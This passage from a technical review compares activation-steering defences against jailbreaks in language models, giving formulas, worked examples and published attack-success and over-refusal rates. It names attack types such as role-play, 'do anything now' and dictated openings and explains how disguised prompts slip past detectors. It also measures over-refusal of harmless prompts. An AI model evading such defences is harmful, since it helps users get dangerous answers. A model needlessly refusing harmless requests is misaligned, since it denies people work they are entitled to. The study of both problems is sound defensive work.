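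P comes from the eigenvectors of BBᵀ, a matrix whose size doesn't grow with the number of prompts. It has the same null space as B because, for any vector x:

xᵀBBᵀx = |Bᵀx|²

The right-hand side is zero only if x is at right angles to every harmless activation. If U holds the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero, then P = UUᵀ.

For the harmful prompts, let M hold their activations and let R have the same number of columns, each equal to r. T should make TPM close to R without overfitting, so Sheng and colleagues minimise:

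|TPM − R|² + c|TP|²

The constant c sets the penalty for large entries. Setting the derivative to zero gives a solution that needs no gradual training:

T = RMᵀP(PMMᵀP + cP)⁺

The symbol ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which acts as an inverse for matrices that don't have one. On Llama-3.1-8B the whole procedure took 90 seconds, while fine-tuning the model to refuse took 20 minutes with the same amount of data.

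In two dimensions, suppose the harmless training activations are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the only harmful one is (3, 1), and r = (3, 4). The harmless activations lie on one line through the origin, and the null space consists of the multiples of (2, −1). With no penalty, the solution for an activation h = (x, y) is:

Δh = ((2x − y) ÷ 5) × r

| Prompt | Activation | (2x − y) ÷ 5 | Push Δh |
|---|---|---|---|
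| Harmless, in training | (1, 2) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Harmful, in training | (3, 1) | 1 | (3, 4) |
| New harmless request that sounds alarming | (2, 2) | 0.4 | (1.2, 1.6) |
| New jailbreak | (2, 3) | 0.2 | (0.6, 0.8) |

Δ works exactly as intended on the training prompts, but it steers the new harmless request twice as strongly as the new jailbreak. The guarantee holds only for activations that are combinations of those from the harmless training prompts.

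The guarantee is also approximate in a real model. Sheng and colleagues use about 14,000 harmless prompts, many more than Llama's 4,096 dimensions, so the prompts leave few directions, if any, completely unused. They treat the smallest eigenvalues, typically the lowest 60%, as zero, which leaves a small push on harmless prompts.

Their main comparison covers seven attacks, none of which appears in the training data. The next table shows attack success rates, converted from their average defence rates, and counts an XSTest prompt as refused if the model didn't fully answer it. Jailbreak Antidote and the always-on vector steer with the same strength on every prompt, while CAST turns steering either on or off for each prompt.

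| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B: attacks / XSTest refused | Qwen2.5-7B: attacks / XSTest refused | Gemma-2-9B: attacks / XSTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% / 7.6% | 79.4% / 2.8% | 75.3% / 18.0% |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 23.1% / 15.2% | 52.9% / 10.8% | 56.1% / 29.2% |
| CAST | 19.4% / 10.0% | 32.7% / 6.4% | 27.0% / 23.6% |
| AlphaSteer's r, always on | 0.0% / 96.0% | 0.0% / 28.4% | 0.6% / 94.0% |
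| AlphaSteer | 8.1% / 8.8% | 2.7% / 4.4% | 1.8% / 20.8% |

AlphaSteer keeps most of the protection of the always-on vector with little of its over-refusal. On Llama, the Wilson intervals for XSTest refusals with and without AlphaSteer (5.9% to 13.0% and 4.9% to 11.6%) almost coincide. The always-on figure of 28.4% for Qwen probably makes the vector look better than it is, because the judge counted any attempt at an answer as compliance, however poor, and with that steering Qwen solved only one of 100 school-level maths problems from GSM8K.

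CAST solved none of the maths problems on any of the three models, apparently because it flagged them as harmful. AlphaSteer's accuracy on the same problems stayed within three points of the undefended models' accuracy, but its harmless training data included 900 maths problems, so the test was similar to what it was trained on.

### MARS

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) extends input-dependent steering to models that accept images and video. Unsafe images are hard to collect, so D'Incà and colleagues take the refusal direction from text prompts alone. In the models they examined, however, images score high along this direction regardless of content. To correct for this, they subtract the average activation for randomly coloured images from every activation. Molmo2 refused to describe 7.3% of safe images with this correction and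 99.2% without it.

Their method, MARS, then applies a one-sided rule. For a centred activation h and a refusal direction d of length one:

s = ReLU(h · d) × d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so activations on the harmless side get no push. D'Incà and colleagues set the strength of the remaining pushes by distance. If ρ is the distance from h to the nearer of two averages, one for refused and one for answered text prompts, then, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

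push = ρ × s ÷ |s|

For example, let d be (0.6, 0.8), the average for answered prompts (−1, −1) and the average for refused prompts (2, 3).

| Centred activation | h · d | s | Distance ρ | Length of push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.0 | (1.2, 1.6) | 2 | 2 |
| (2, −1) | 0.4 | (0.24, 0.32) | 3 | 3 |
| (1, −1) | −0.2 | (0, 0) | 2 | 0 |

Dividing by |s| cancels the size of h · d and leaves only its sign. The activation that scores 0.4 gets a stronger push than the one that scores 2.0, and one with a slightly negative score gets none. MARS therefore works more like a gate with its threshold at zero than a push that grows with apparent harm.

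D'Incà and colleagues tested MARS on five models with pairs of safe and unsafe images. Depending on the model, it raised refusals of unsafe images from 0.2–22.9% to 43.3–78.5%, and refusals of safe ones from at most 0.5% to 0.6–10.3%. On harmful videos paired with innocent-looking questions, Qwen3-VL's refusals rose from 28.8% to 88.2%, but InternVL 3.5's rose only from 4.7% to 11.9%. Accuracy on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, barely changed in four models. In Qwen3.5 it fell from 50.8% to 38.2%, a large loss that D'Incà and colleagues describe as modest over-refusal.

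AdaSteer, fitted on text, barely changed how often models refused unsafe images in the same test. On Gemma 3, for example, the refusal rate rose from 18.2% to 18.7%. Positions that separate harmful from harmless text may not separate harmful from harmless inputs of other kinds.

### FGAS

In *Detecting What Queries Seek*, Luo, Wei and Zhao (2026) improve the detector's score but keep the yes-or-no decision. Besides attention, each transformer layer has a feed-forward part, which researchers often interpret as retrieving stored knowledge. Luo and colleagues argue that even when a request is disguised, the model still has to retrieve knowledge about its harmful subject, so the feed-forward output should reveal the intent better than the residual stream, which mixes that knowledge with other information.

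Their method, FGAS, averages this output over all the prompt's tokens and uses principal component analysis to reduce it to a few dimensions. It then steers at full strength if:

cosine(f, harmful average) − cosine(f, harmless average) ≥ θ

Here f is the reduced output, and a grid search picks the layer, the number of dimensions and the threshold θ.

Across five attacks, FGAS cut attack success from 33.6% to 2.2% on Phi4-mini, from 56.0% to 2.6% on Gemma3-4B and from 56.0% to 2.0% on Qwen3-8B. The share of XSTest prompts that the models answered fully fell by only 4.0, 0.8 and 1.2 points. Steering strengths up to 3 hardly affected Qwen's answers to harmless prompts, as expected when the gate leaves nearly all of them unsteered. The models and attacks differ from those in the AdaSteer and AlphaSteer tests, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but FGAS shows that a defence can score well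 on such tests without grading the steering strength.

### TERM

The method in *TERM* adds no refusal direction and adjusts its strength as the reply develops. It monitors attention entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its attention over the available tokens. If token i gets a share pᵢ of the attention and there are K tokens:

H = −(sum of pᵢ × log pᵢ) ÷ log K

H is 0 when all the attention goes to one token and 1 when every token gets an equal share. TERM measures H at the end of the prompt, then subtracts this baseline and a small margin from the value during the reply. It rescales the difference, converts it to a number η between 0 and 1, and keeps a running average C:

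new C = ρ × old C + (1 − ρ) × η

Here ρ controls how long earlier values keep their influence. At one layer, TERM multiplies the update that the layer would add to the residual stream by:

ω = 1 − βC, but never less than −1

With β = 2, for instance, C = 0.1 keeps 80% of the update, C = 0.5 removes it, and C = 0.8 applies 60% of it in the opposite direction.

On AdaSteer's three models and seven attacks, TERM reduced attack success to 3.0% on Llama, 1.6% on Qwen and 10.7% on Gemma. Over-refusal on XSTest and OKTest was 1.4%, 0.6% and 6.8%, in the same order, which was lower than without a defence. TERM helped less on other models. Attack success on Qwen3-8B fell only from 33.3% to 31.6%, and over-refusal on Qwen3-14B rose from 2.9% to 7.4%.

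It isn't clear from the formula why reversing a layer's update should restore refusal. *TERM* offers evidence from Llama that the reversal moves activations for GCG attacks towards the refusal direction and activations for XSTest prompts away from it. This selectivity depends on the calibration. Over-refusal on Llama rose to 77.8% without the prompt baseline and to 83.4% without the running average.

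### The detector inside a graded method

A defence that treats harmful and harmless prompts differently needs some signal that distinguishes them. This includes graded methods, even though they seem to work without a detector. D'Incà and colleagues point out that MARS has no explicit classification step, and Sheng and colleagues present AlphaSteer as an alternative to thresholds set by hand.

In AlphaSteer this signal is an ordinary linear probe without a threshold. Every column of R is the same vector r, so every column of the solution Δ must be a multiple of r. The matrix therefore reduces to a list of weights w:

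Δh = (w · h) × r

In the two-dimensional example, the score w · h is the term (2x − y) ÷ 5. AlphaSteer always adds the same direction, r, and varies only the amount. On Llama, the always-on version of r stopped every attack, while AlphaSteer let 8.1% succeed, probably mostly because their w · h scores were too low.

The other methods also depend on a score. AdaSteer uses two positions, and MARS uses the sign of a projection. TERM's signal is less direct because attention entropy does not measure harm, and *TERM* says that C is not a label of harmfulness. Its developers still chose which layer to monitor by checking how well entropy there separates harmful requests from maths problems.

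A graded push can therefore soften the detector's mistakes but can't remove them. A harmless prompt that lies near harmful ones still gets pushed, and the model still either answers or refuses. The mistakes are also harder to count, because a method without a threshold has no flag rate. A comparable check would be to report the distribution of push sizes on each set of prompts, since an average close to zero can hide a few harmless prompts that get large pushes. Sheng and colleagues plot such a distribution for AlphaSteer, and Zhao and colleagues give averages for AdaSteer.

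It is also unclear how much of the improvement over yes-or-no gates comes from the grading. On Gemma-2-9B, attacks succeeded against CAST 65.9% of the time in Zhao and colleagues' test and 27.0% in Sheng and colleagues'. CAST's results probably depend heavily on how well researchers tune it for each model. A fairer test would use the same score, such as w · h, once as a multiplier and once with a threshold. None of the main comparisons in these five papers does this.

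### Harmless prompts in these tests

The main tests on harmless prompts for the four text-based methods use XSTest and ordinary instructions. Two of the methods also use OKTest, and some add maths or knowledge questions. For MARS, the main tests use safe images and university-level questions. None of these tests puts a harmless request inside a jailbreak template, so the low over-refusal rates don't show how the methods treat such requests.

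AlphaSteer's training data gives a specific reason to doubt that the push would be small. Half of its 2,000 harmful prompts come from a jailbreak collection, while its harmless prompts are plain, so w could give weight to features of the jailbreak templates. A wrapped question about yoga might also have an activation unlike those of the everyday instructions in B, in which case the null-space constraint would not protect it. Adding wrapped benign prompts to B would be a quick remedy, because Δ takes little time to compute. But Δ maps every direction that the constraint protects to zero, so the remedy could weaken the defence if jailbroken harmful requests differ from harmless ones mainly along those directions.

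## What a gate adds to unconditional restoration

Adding a detector to an always-on push has two effects. Harmless prompts that the detector doesn't flag no longer get the push, and neither do the attacks it misses. Let D be the share of attacks that the detector flags (called c in the earlier formula) and F the share of harmless prompts that it flags. As before, attacks succeed at rate a₁ with the push and a₀ without it. Let o₁ and o₀ be the over-refusal rates with and without the push. Flagged prompts go to the steered model and the rest go to the unmodified one, so:

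gated attack success ≈ D × a₁ + (1 − D) × a₀

gated over-refusal ≈ F × o₁ + (1 − F) × o₀

Comparing these with the always-on rates gives the cost and the benefit of the detector:

extra successful attacks ≈ (1 − D) × (a₀ − a₁)

wrong refusals avoided ≈ (1 − F) × (o₁ − o₀)

In the earlier Falcon-Mamba example, a detector that missed one attack in ten gave an attack success rate of 14.3%, 9.3 percentage points higher than with the push always on. The model refuses 12.0% of alarming-sounding harmless prompts without the push and 86.0% with it. If the detector also flagged 10% of these prompts, the model would refuse 19.4% of them, 66.6 points lower than with the push always on.

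In both products, the first factor depends on the detector and the second on the push. A detector can't make an ineffective push stop attacks. If the push causes no wrong refusals, a gate has none to prevent and can only let through attacks the detector misses.

### When flags and outcomes are related

The formulas assume that the push has the same average effect on flagged prompts as on other prompts of the same kind. The exact version doesn't need this assumption:

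gated over-refusal = o₀ + average of (f × d)

For each harmless prompt, f is 1 if the detector flags it and 0 otherwise, and d is 1 if the push turns an answer into a refusal, −1 if it does the reverse and 0 otherwise. The average of f × d equals F × (o₁ − o₀) only if f and d are uncorrelated.

Suppose the undefended model refuses 12 of 100 alarming-sounding prompts, the steered model refuses those 12 and 74 more, and the detector flags 10 of the 100. The approximate formula gives an over-refusal rate of 19.4%. But the actual rate is 12% if all 10 flagged prompts are among the 12 that the undefended model already refuses, and 22% if they are all among the 74 that only the steered model refuses.

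The same problem can make the estimate for attacks too optimistic. If attacks succeed 28% of the time without the push and 2% with it, a detector that flags 90% of them should give an attack success rate of 4.6%. But a disguise that hides harm from the detector may also hide it from the model. If every missed attack succeeds, the rate is between 10% and 12%. An attacker who searches for prompts that get past both would make the attacks the detector misses more likely to succeed.

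### Why the always-on version is the baseline

Testing only the gated system can't separate the detector's effect from the push's. Low over-refusal could mean that the push barely affects harmless prompts or that the detector never triggered it on them. High attack success could mean that the push is too weak or that the detector missed the attacks.

Bosco and Srinivasan ran into the second problem on RWKV-6. They wanted to know whether pushing towards refusal while removing the persona direction, which had worked against a strong role-play attack on Mistral-7B, would also work on this model. Their detector flagged every harmful prompt when asked plainly but none of them inside a "do anything now" role-play. The gated replies were therefore identical with every correction they tried. When they switched off the detector and applied the corrections to every prompt, the results differed greatly:

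| Correction applied to every prompt | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 19.0% |
| Push towards refusal | 8.0% |
| Remove the persona direction | 77.5% |
| Both | 57.0% |

The push alone would have lowered attack success by 11 points, but the gate eliminated that benefit because D was zero. The other two corrections would have made the model much less safe, so a better detector would have raised attack success with either one. The gated test did not show the push's benefit or the harm from the other two corrections.

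An unconditional test can also reveal a defence that works by refusing everything. In an earlier version of their paper, Bosco and Srinivasan steered Zamba2-7B on every prompt but generated replies only to harmful ones. They later added 100 harmless prompts and found that steering the attention output raised over-refusal from 11.0% to 99.0%. They concluded that much of the fall in attack success came from the model refusing essentially everything. Steering the output of the model's other component, which carries information in a running state, raised over-refusal to 63.0%.

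With an added detector that flagged every attack and none of the harmless prompts, attack success fell from 31.7% to 0.0% with the push at the attention output and to 5.0% at the other site. Over-refusal stayed at 3.0%, the undefended rate in that run. An operator still needs the 99.0% figure, because it shows what is likely to happen to a harmless prompt that the detector flags by mistake.

### The same push with and without a detector

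Bosco and Srinivasan's tests on three other models give the most direct evidence of what a gate adds. They kept the steering direction and strength fixed and changed only whether a detector decided when to steer. They measured each attack success rate on 200 harmful prompts and each over-refusal rate on 100 harmless prompts that sound alarming.

| Model and attack | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, gated or always-on | Over-refusal, gated | Over-refusal, always-on |
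|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba, dictated opening | 98.0% | 5.0% | 12.0% | 86.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba, role-play | 81.5% | 30.0% | 12.0% | 86.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba, fictional framing | 87.0% | 16.5% | 12.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, dictated opening | 28.0% | 2.0% | 10.0% | 87.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, role-play | 0.5% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fictional framing | 19.5% | 1.0% | 10.0% | 87.0% |
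| Mistral-7B, dictated opening | 96.0% | 15.0% | 11.0% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-7B, role-play | 63.5% | 78.0% | 11.0% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-7B, fictional framing | 96.5% | 81.5% | 11.0% | 69.0% |

The over-refusal rate with the gate equals the undefended rate on all three models. Its difference from the always-on rate is far too large to be due to chance. For Falcon-Mamba, the Wilson intervals are 7.0% to 19.8% with the gate and 77.9% to 91.5% with always-on restoration.

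The gated and ungated systems had equal attack success rates because the detector flagged every attack in the test (D = 1), so both systems steered every attacked prompt in the same way. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore give a single attack success figure for both versions of Llama and Mistral. These results don't show that the gate would keep all the protection if the detector missed some attacks. The gated over-refusal rates also depend on the test conditions, because the detector flagged no harmless prompts (F = 0) and the unmodified model answered all of them.

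The experiment therefore shows that a perfect detector could prevent 58 to 77 percentage points of over-refusal with this push. It doesn't show how an imperfect detector would perform. The harmless prompts were of the kind the detector had learned not to flag, and F can be much higher for harmless prompts inside a jailbreak template.

Mistral's results show why the detector and the push need separate tests. Role-play attacks succeeded more often with the push than without it, although the detector flagged all of them. Bosco and Srinivasan attribute this to a pattern they saw on Falcon-Mamba, where replies began with a refusal but went on to comply. A detector that missed some of these attacks would have given a lower attack success rate. With a D of 50%, the formula gives 70.8%, compared with 78.0% for a perfect detector.

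### A fixed refusal from the same detector

A second baseline keeps the detector and replaces the steered reply with a stock refusal. No flagged attack succeeds and the system refuses every flagged harmless prompt, so a₁ is 0 and o₁ is 1:

attack success with a fixed refusal ≈ (1 − D) × a₀

over-refusal with a fixed refusal = F + (1 − F) × (over-refusal on unflagged prompts)

Compared with a steering gate, the fixed refusal lowers attack success by about D × a₁ and raises over-refusal by about F × (1 − o₁). Steering has an advantage only if the steered model still answers many of the harmless prompts that the detector wrongly flags.

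Bosco and Srinivasan measured this in their test of Falcon-Mamba on OR-Bench's hard subset. The steered model refused 94% of the prompts that the detector flagged, so steering prevented very few wrong refusals. The formulas, with the flag rate of 21% and the undefended rate of 32.5% for unflagged prompts, come close to the measured results:

| Action on flagged prompts | Calculation | Predicted over-refusal | Measured over-refusal |
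|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 0.21 × 1.00 + 0.79 × 0.325 | 46.7% | 47.5% |
| Steering | 0.21 × 0.94 + 0.79 × 0.325 | 45.4% | 46.3% |

The percentages are consistent with a sample of 80 prompts, of which the detector flagged 17. The fixed refusal would then produce 38 refusals in total, one more than steering. The undefended model would have refused 5 of the 17 flagged prompts (29%) and 21 of the 63 others (33%). Both predictions are slightly low because they assume these two rates are equal.

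The detector flagged almost none of XSTest's safe prompts, and gated and unconditional restoration both left over-refusal at 2.0%, the same as with no defence. Both also cut attack success from 100% to 0%. These figures come from a keyword check, but Llama Guard agreed with it on all 50 steered replies that Bosco and Srinivasan regenerated and rescored. They present the gate as a way to study where models represent refusal, not as the better defence.

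Calling it a tie overstates how well steering does, because steering matches a fixed refusal only when it stops an attack completely. In the main tests, some role-play and fictional-framing attacks still succeeded against the steered Falcon-Mamba, although the results imply that the detector flagged essentially all of them. A fixed refusal would have stopped every flagged attack. On Mistral, it would have cut the success rate of role-play attacks to 0%, while steering raised it to 78.0%.

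The remaining argument for steering is that it can fit the reply to the request. Attack success and over-refusal don't measure this, so a study that claims this advantage needs to test whether steered replies are more useful than a stock message.

### PatchBench

Detectors were much less accurate in *PatchBench*, where Canesse and colleagues also compared steering with and without a gate. For each model, they used 50 of the benchmark's harmful prompts, plus each prompt's harmful variants and harmless neighbours. Their always-on control adds a refusal direction to every prompt, while their gated version, CAST, adds the same direction at the same strength only when its detector flags the prompt. They also tested the two graded methods, AlphaSteer and AdaSteer.

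Each cell below gives the share of harmful prompts refused, followed by the share of harmless prompts refused. A good defence has a high first number and a low second one. The second number is 100% minus the published preservation score.

| Model | No steering | Always-on | CAST | AlphaSteer | AdaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1% / 1.4% | 95.6% / 33.2% | 82.5% / 17.6% | 92.5% / 5.8% | 87.9% / 15.6% |
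| Mistral-7B | 32.2% / 0.8% | 89.9% / 36.8% | 67.5% / 8.6% | 73.2% / 4.2% | 77.2% / 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.2% / 2.9% | 88.4% / 52.2% | 81.5% / 29.2% | 87.7% / 26.2% | 88.5% / 34.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18.2% / 1.2% | 87.1% / 71.6% | 58.5% / 23.2% | 65.8% / 5.2% | 87.6% / 13.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 18.0% / 1.4% | 62.5% / 5.5% | 44.6% / 5.4% | 79.7% / 25.2% | 73.6% / 15.8% |

Compared with restoring refusal on every prompt, the gate reduced over-refusal by 16 to 48 percentage points on the first four models, but it also reduced refusals of harmful prompts by 7 to 29 points. On Llama-4-Scout, a much larger model with 109 billion parameters, it reduced over-refusal by only 0.1 points and refusals of harmful prompts by 17.9 points. Restoration on Scout was already fairly selective without the gate, so the detector had little over-refusal to prevent but still missed attacks.

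Canesse and colleagues don't report how often their detector flagged each kind of prompt, but rearranging the accounting formula gives an estimate:

implied flag rate = (gated rate − undefended rate) ÷ (always-on rate − undefended rate)

The same calculation works for accuracy on MMLU, the academic exam. On Qwen, the always-on push lowered accuracy by 20.81 points and the gated push by 3.44, so the detector flagged roughly 17% of the questions.

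| Model | Implied D, harmful prompts | Implied F, harmless neighbours | Implied F, exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 76% | 51% | 17% |
| Mistral-7B | 61% | 22% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 53% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58% | 31% | 3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 60% | 98% | not tested |

These estimates assume that whether a prompt is flagged is unrelated to how much the push affects it, and that flagged prompts got the full push. The second assumption may be wrong for CAST, which steers only layers after the one where it checks its condition. It may have steered fewer layers than the always-on version, which would make the implied rates too low. Scout's 98% is unreliable because the push added only about four points of over-refusal, so the result depends on a few prompts.

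F depends on the prompts as well as the detector. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was about 1% for exam questions and 53% for harmless prompts that resembled attacks. Lee and colleagues' original test of CAST implied an F of about 1.5% for Hermes on everyday instructions. The training data is probably part of the reason. Canesse and colleagues built the condition by pairing unsafe prompts with everyday Alpaca instructions, so a harmless question about weapons may look more like the unsafe examples than the safe ones.

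The gate's measured benefit also depends on which model writes the harmless neighbours. The main results use prompts written by Mistral Large, and Canesse and colleagues repeated the test on four models with GPT-4o as the writer. Average over-refusal hardly changed for the always-on push, from 48.5% to 47.2%, but rose from 19.7% to 26.1% for CAST. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gate's reduction in over-refusal shrank from 23.0 points to 8.0. The methods' ranking, averaged over the four models, stayed the same.

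AlphaSteer refused more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones than CAST on all four smaller models. This comparison is less controlled because AlphaSteer uses a different refusal direction and a separately tuned steering strength. On Scout, AlphaSteer refused many more harmful prompts than CAST but also nearly five times as many harmless ones.

### When attacks are rare

Most test sets contain about as many attacks as harmless prompts, or more. In real traffic, where harmless prompts can far outnumber attacks, a small change in over-refusal can affect more prompts than a large change in attack success. The following example uses invented traffic of 100,000 prompts a day, of which 100 are attacks, 1,000 are harmless but sound alarming, and 98,900 are ordinary.

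For the attacks and the alarming-sounding prompts, this example uses Falcon-Mamba's rates with and without the push. The other rates are assumptions: the undefended model refuses no ordinary prompts, the push makes it refuse 1% of them, and the detector flags 90% of attacks, 10% of alarming-sounding prompts and 0.1% of ordinary ones.

| Defence | Harmful answers per day | Wrong refusals per day |
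|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 120 |
| Always-on push | 5 | 1,849 |
| Push behind the detector | 14 | 195 |
| Fixed refusal with the same detector | 10 | 307 |

Leaving the push always on stops about nine more attacks a day than the gate does, but it also causes 1,654 more wrong refusals, or about 178 for each additional attack stopped. In a test set with 100 attacks and 100 alarming-sounding prompts, the same rates would give about 7 more wrong refusals for each additional attack stopped. A balanced test can therefore make the always-on push look much better than it would be in practice.

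More than half of the extra wrong refusals come from ordinary prompts, even though the push affects only 1% of them. A study that tests only alarming-sounding prompts would miss these refusals. In this example, steering causes fewer wrong refusals than a fixed refusal because the steered model still answers nearly all of the roughly 99 ordinary prompts that the detector flags by mistake.

Whether 178 wrong refusals are too many depends on how much harm the attack could cause. An operator might accept them to prevent help with a biological weapon but not to prevent an insulting poem. The tradeoff also depends on who sends the prompts. If half the prompts from suspicious accounts were attacks and the rest were ordinary, always-on steering would cause only about one extra wrong refusal for every nine extra attacks it stopped. An operator could keep steering always on for those accounts and use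 the gate for everyone else.

The example treats each attack as a single attempt. A detector that misses one attack in ten gives much less protection against someone who can keep rewording the same request.

### Comparing at equal over-refusal

The controlled comparisons all use a single steering strength for each model, usually one that suits the gated version. A developer with a good detector can steer strongly because few harmless prompts will be affected, but would choose a weaker strength without one. Comparing both versions at the strong setting shows what the detector contributes at that strength, but not whether a well-tuned gate beats a well-tuned always-on defence.

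In *PatchBench*, Canesse and colleagues chose the steering strength that produced the most refusals of harmful prompts without badly damaging the replies, and used the same strength for CAST. They included the always-on version as a control, partly to show how unconditional steering harms responses to harmless prompts. The result on Scout suggests that an always-on version tuned to answer those prompts might have performed quite differently.

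Bosco and Srinivasan's tests on Llama-3.1-8B leave the same question open. They measured attack success at several strengths, and because the detector flagged every attack, the results apply to both versions:

| Steering strength α | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B | Attack success, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 26.0% | 97.0% |
| 0.5 | 7.0% | 98.0% |
| 1.0 | 2.0% | 88.0% |
| 1.5 | 1.0% | 39.0% |
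| 2.0 | 1.0% | 15.0% |

On Llama, an always-on push at α = 0.5 prevents most of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and α = 1.0 prevents nearly all of them. The main comparison used α = 2, which made the model refuse 87.0% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts, up from 10.0% with no defense. Bosco and Srinivasan don't report over-refusal at the weaker settings. If it stayed close to 10.0%, a gate would add little on Llama. A weaker push is less promising on Mistral, where α = 1.0 stopped few attacks.

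They measured both rates at several strengths in their test on one component of Falcon-Mamba, which allows a rough comparison with a gate. The push at strength 2 cut attack success from 100.0% to 17.5% but raised over-refusal from 13.3% to 43.3%. For each weaker always-on push, the last two columns give the D and F a gate would need to produce the same two rates using the push at strength 2.

| Strength of the always-on push | Attack success | Over-refusal | Equivalent D | Equivalent F |
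|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.5% | 13.3% | 9% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 77.5% | 20.0% | 27% | 22% |
| 1.25 | 65.0% | 33.3% | 42% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 57.5% | 36.7% | 52% | 78% |

A detector that flagged prompts at random would have equal D and F. At a strength of 1.0, the weaker push is only slightly better than applying the strong push to randomly chosen prompts, and at 1.25 and 1.5 it is worse. Even a mediocre detector would therefore beat a weaker always-on push on this curve. But there are so few harmless prompts that one refusal changes the over-refusal rate by about 3.3 points, and the steered component differs from the one in the main defence.

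Other results suggest that some weak pushes are more selective. For example, Shah and colleagues' moderate push on Qwen3-8B restored most refusals without causing any on harmless prompts. On prompts like these, adding a gate to the same push couldn't lower over-refusal, and the model would lose protection whenever the gate missed an attack. The gate would be worthwhile only if it allowed a stronger push that stopped more of the remaining jailbreaks.

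Testing a gate at only one strength can be just as misleading. In Bosco and Srinivasan's main comparison, attacks succeeded 100.0% of the time against CAST on Falcon-Mamba at α = 4. When they tried α = 2, the rate fell to 41.0% and over-refusal stayed at 12.0%.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) extends the controlled design to seven models with 7 to 31 billion parameters. It tests the same refusal vector applied to every prompt, only when a CAST-style condition is met, and only when a linear probe flags the prompt, so differences between the two gated versions should mostly reflect their detectors. But it uses the same steering strength (α = 1.3) and the same layer for every vector-based method on every model, and it scores attack success mainly by keywords. A single strength is unlikely to suit all seven models. Canesse and colleagues selected values from 0.25 for Mistral-7B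 to 550 for Gemma-3-4B, although the length of each model's steering vector also affects these numbers.

Sheng and colleagues varied the steering strength when they compared AlphaSteer with other steering methods. The other methods maintained performance on ordinary tasks only at low strengths, while AlphaSteer maintained it as its protection increased. This is closer to a fair comparison, but it doesn't compare how often attacks succeed when the methods wrongly refuse harmless prompts at the same rate.

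A fairer test would start with a limit on over-refusal, such as two percentage points above the undefended rate, on a fixed mixture of harmless prompts. Within that limit, researchers would tune the strength of always-on restoration, the threshold and strength of gated restoration together, and the threshold of a detector that triggers a fixed refusal. They would then compare attack success on prompts not used for tuning. The harmless set would need to be larger than in these studies. With 100 prompts, an over-refusal rate of 12.0% has a 95% confidence interval from 7.0% to 19.8%, which is too wide to confirm that two defences are within two percentage points of each other.

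## Whether the detector reads harm or the look of an attack

In the comparisons above, the benefit of a gate depends on how often the detector flags attacks (D) and harmless prompts (F). Both rates can look perfect when only the harmful test prompts use a jailbreak template, because the detector may be recognising the template rather than harm.

Training data can create the same problem. If every harmful training prompt is in a template and every harmless one is plain, the template predicts the label perfectly. The template is also easier to learn than harm, because its wording barely changes between prompts. Training on such data doesn't penalise a detector for relying on the template.

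### The two-by-two test

Separating the two explanations requires harmful and harmless prompts, each with and without a jailbreak template. In a made-up example, two numbers represent each prompt. A harmless prompt without the template is at (0, 0), harmful content adds (2, 1), and the template adds (3, 0). The detector's score is twice the first number plus the second, and it flags any prompt that scores above 2.5.

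| | Plain | Wrapped in a template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (0, 0), score 0, not flagged | (3, 0), score 6, flagged |
| Harmful | (2, 1), score 5, flagged | (5, 1), score 11, flagged |

The usual test covers only plain harmless prompts and harmful prompts wrapped in a jailbreak template, and the detector classifies both correctly. Its only mistake is to flag harmless prompts wrapped in the template. It also catches plain harmful prompts, which a detector that responded only to the template would miss, so it responds to both harm and the template.

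Bosco and Srinivasan found this pattern in most of their models. For each model, they trained a detector on plain prompts, some harmful and some harmless but alarming-sounding. They then trained a second version with wrapped prompts of both kinds added. The table gives the share of wrapped harmless prompts that each version flagged. Zamba2 appears twice because they tested a detector on each of its two components.

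| Model | Trained on plain prompts only | Trained on plain and wrapped prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 78% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 0% |
| RWKV-6 | 0% | 0% |
| Zamba2-7B, attention output | 100% | 0% |
| Zamba2-7B, running-state output | 100% | 100% |

The wrapped benign prompts also sounded alarming, but the detectors flagged almost no prompts of this kind without the template, so the template caused the false alarms. The first versions can't have learned the template as a shortcut, because their training data contained no templates. More likely, as in the made-up example, the template shifts the activations in a direction that raises the score, and nothing in the training data taught the detector to discount that shift.

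A flag rate of 78% could have a large effect on over-refusal. As an illustration, suppose Falcon-Mamba refused wrapped benign prompts as often as it refuses plain alarming-sounding ones, which is 12.0% of the time without the push and 86.0% with it. The accounting formula from the previous section then gives:

over-refusal with steering = 0.78 × 86.0% + 0.22 × 12.0% = 69.7%

over-refusal with a fixed refusal = 0.78 × 100% + 0.22 × 12.0% = 80.6%

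With the retrained detector, both would be 12.0%. If 500 of the 100,000 daily prompts in the earlier traffic example were of this kind, the original detector would cause about 290 extra wrong refusals a day with steering. The gate added 75 in that example. The true rates could be lower if the template also makes the model refuse less often.

Attack success does not reveal the problem. When Bosco and Srinivasan replaced the first detector with the retrained one, attack success under dictated openings went from 15.0% to 14.0% on Mistral and from 1.0% to 0.0% on Llama. Both detectors flagged every wrapped harmful prompt, so the steering was the same. Measuring only attack success and refusals of plain harmless prompts would have made the two detectors look equally good.

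### Why retraining works, and where it fails

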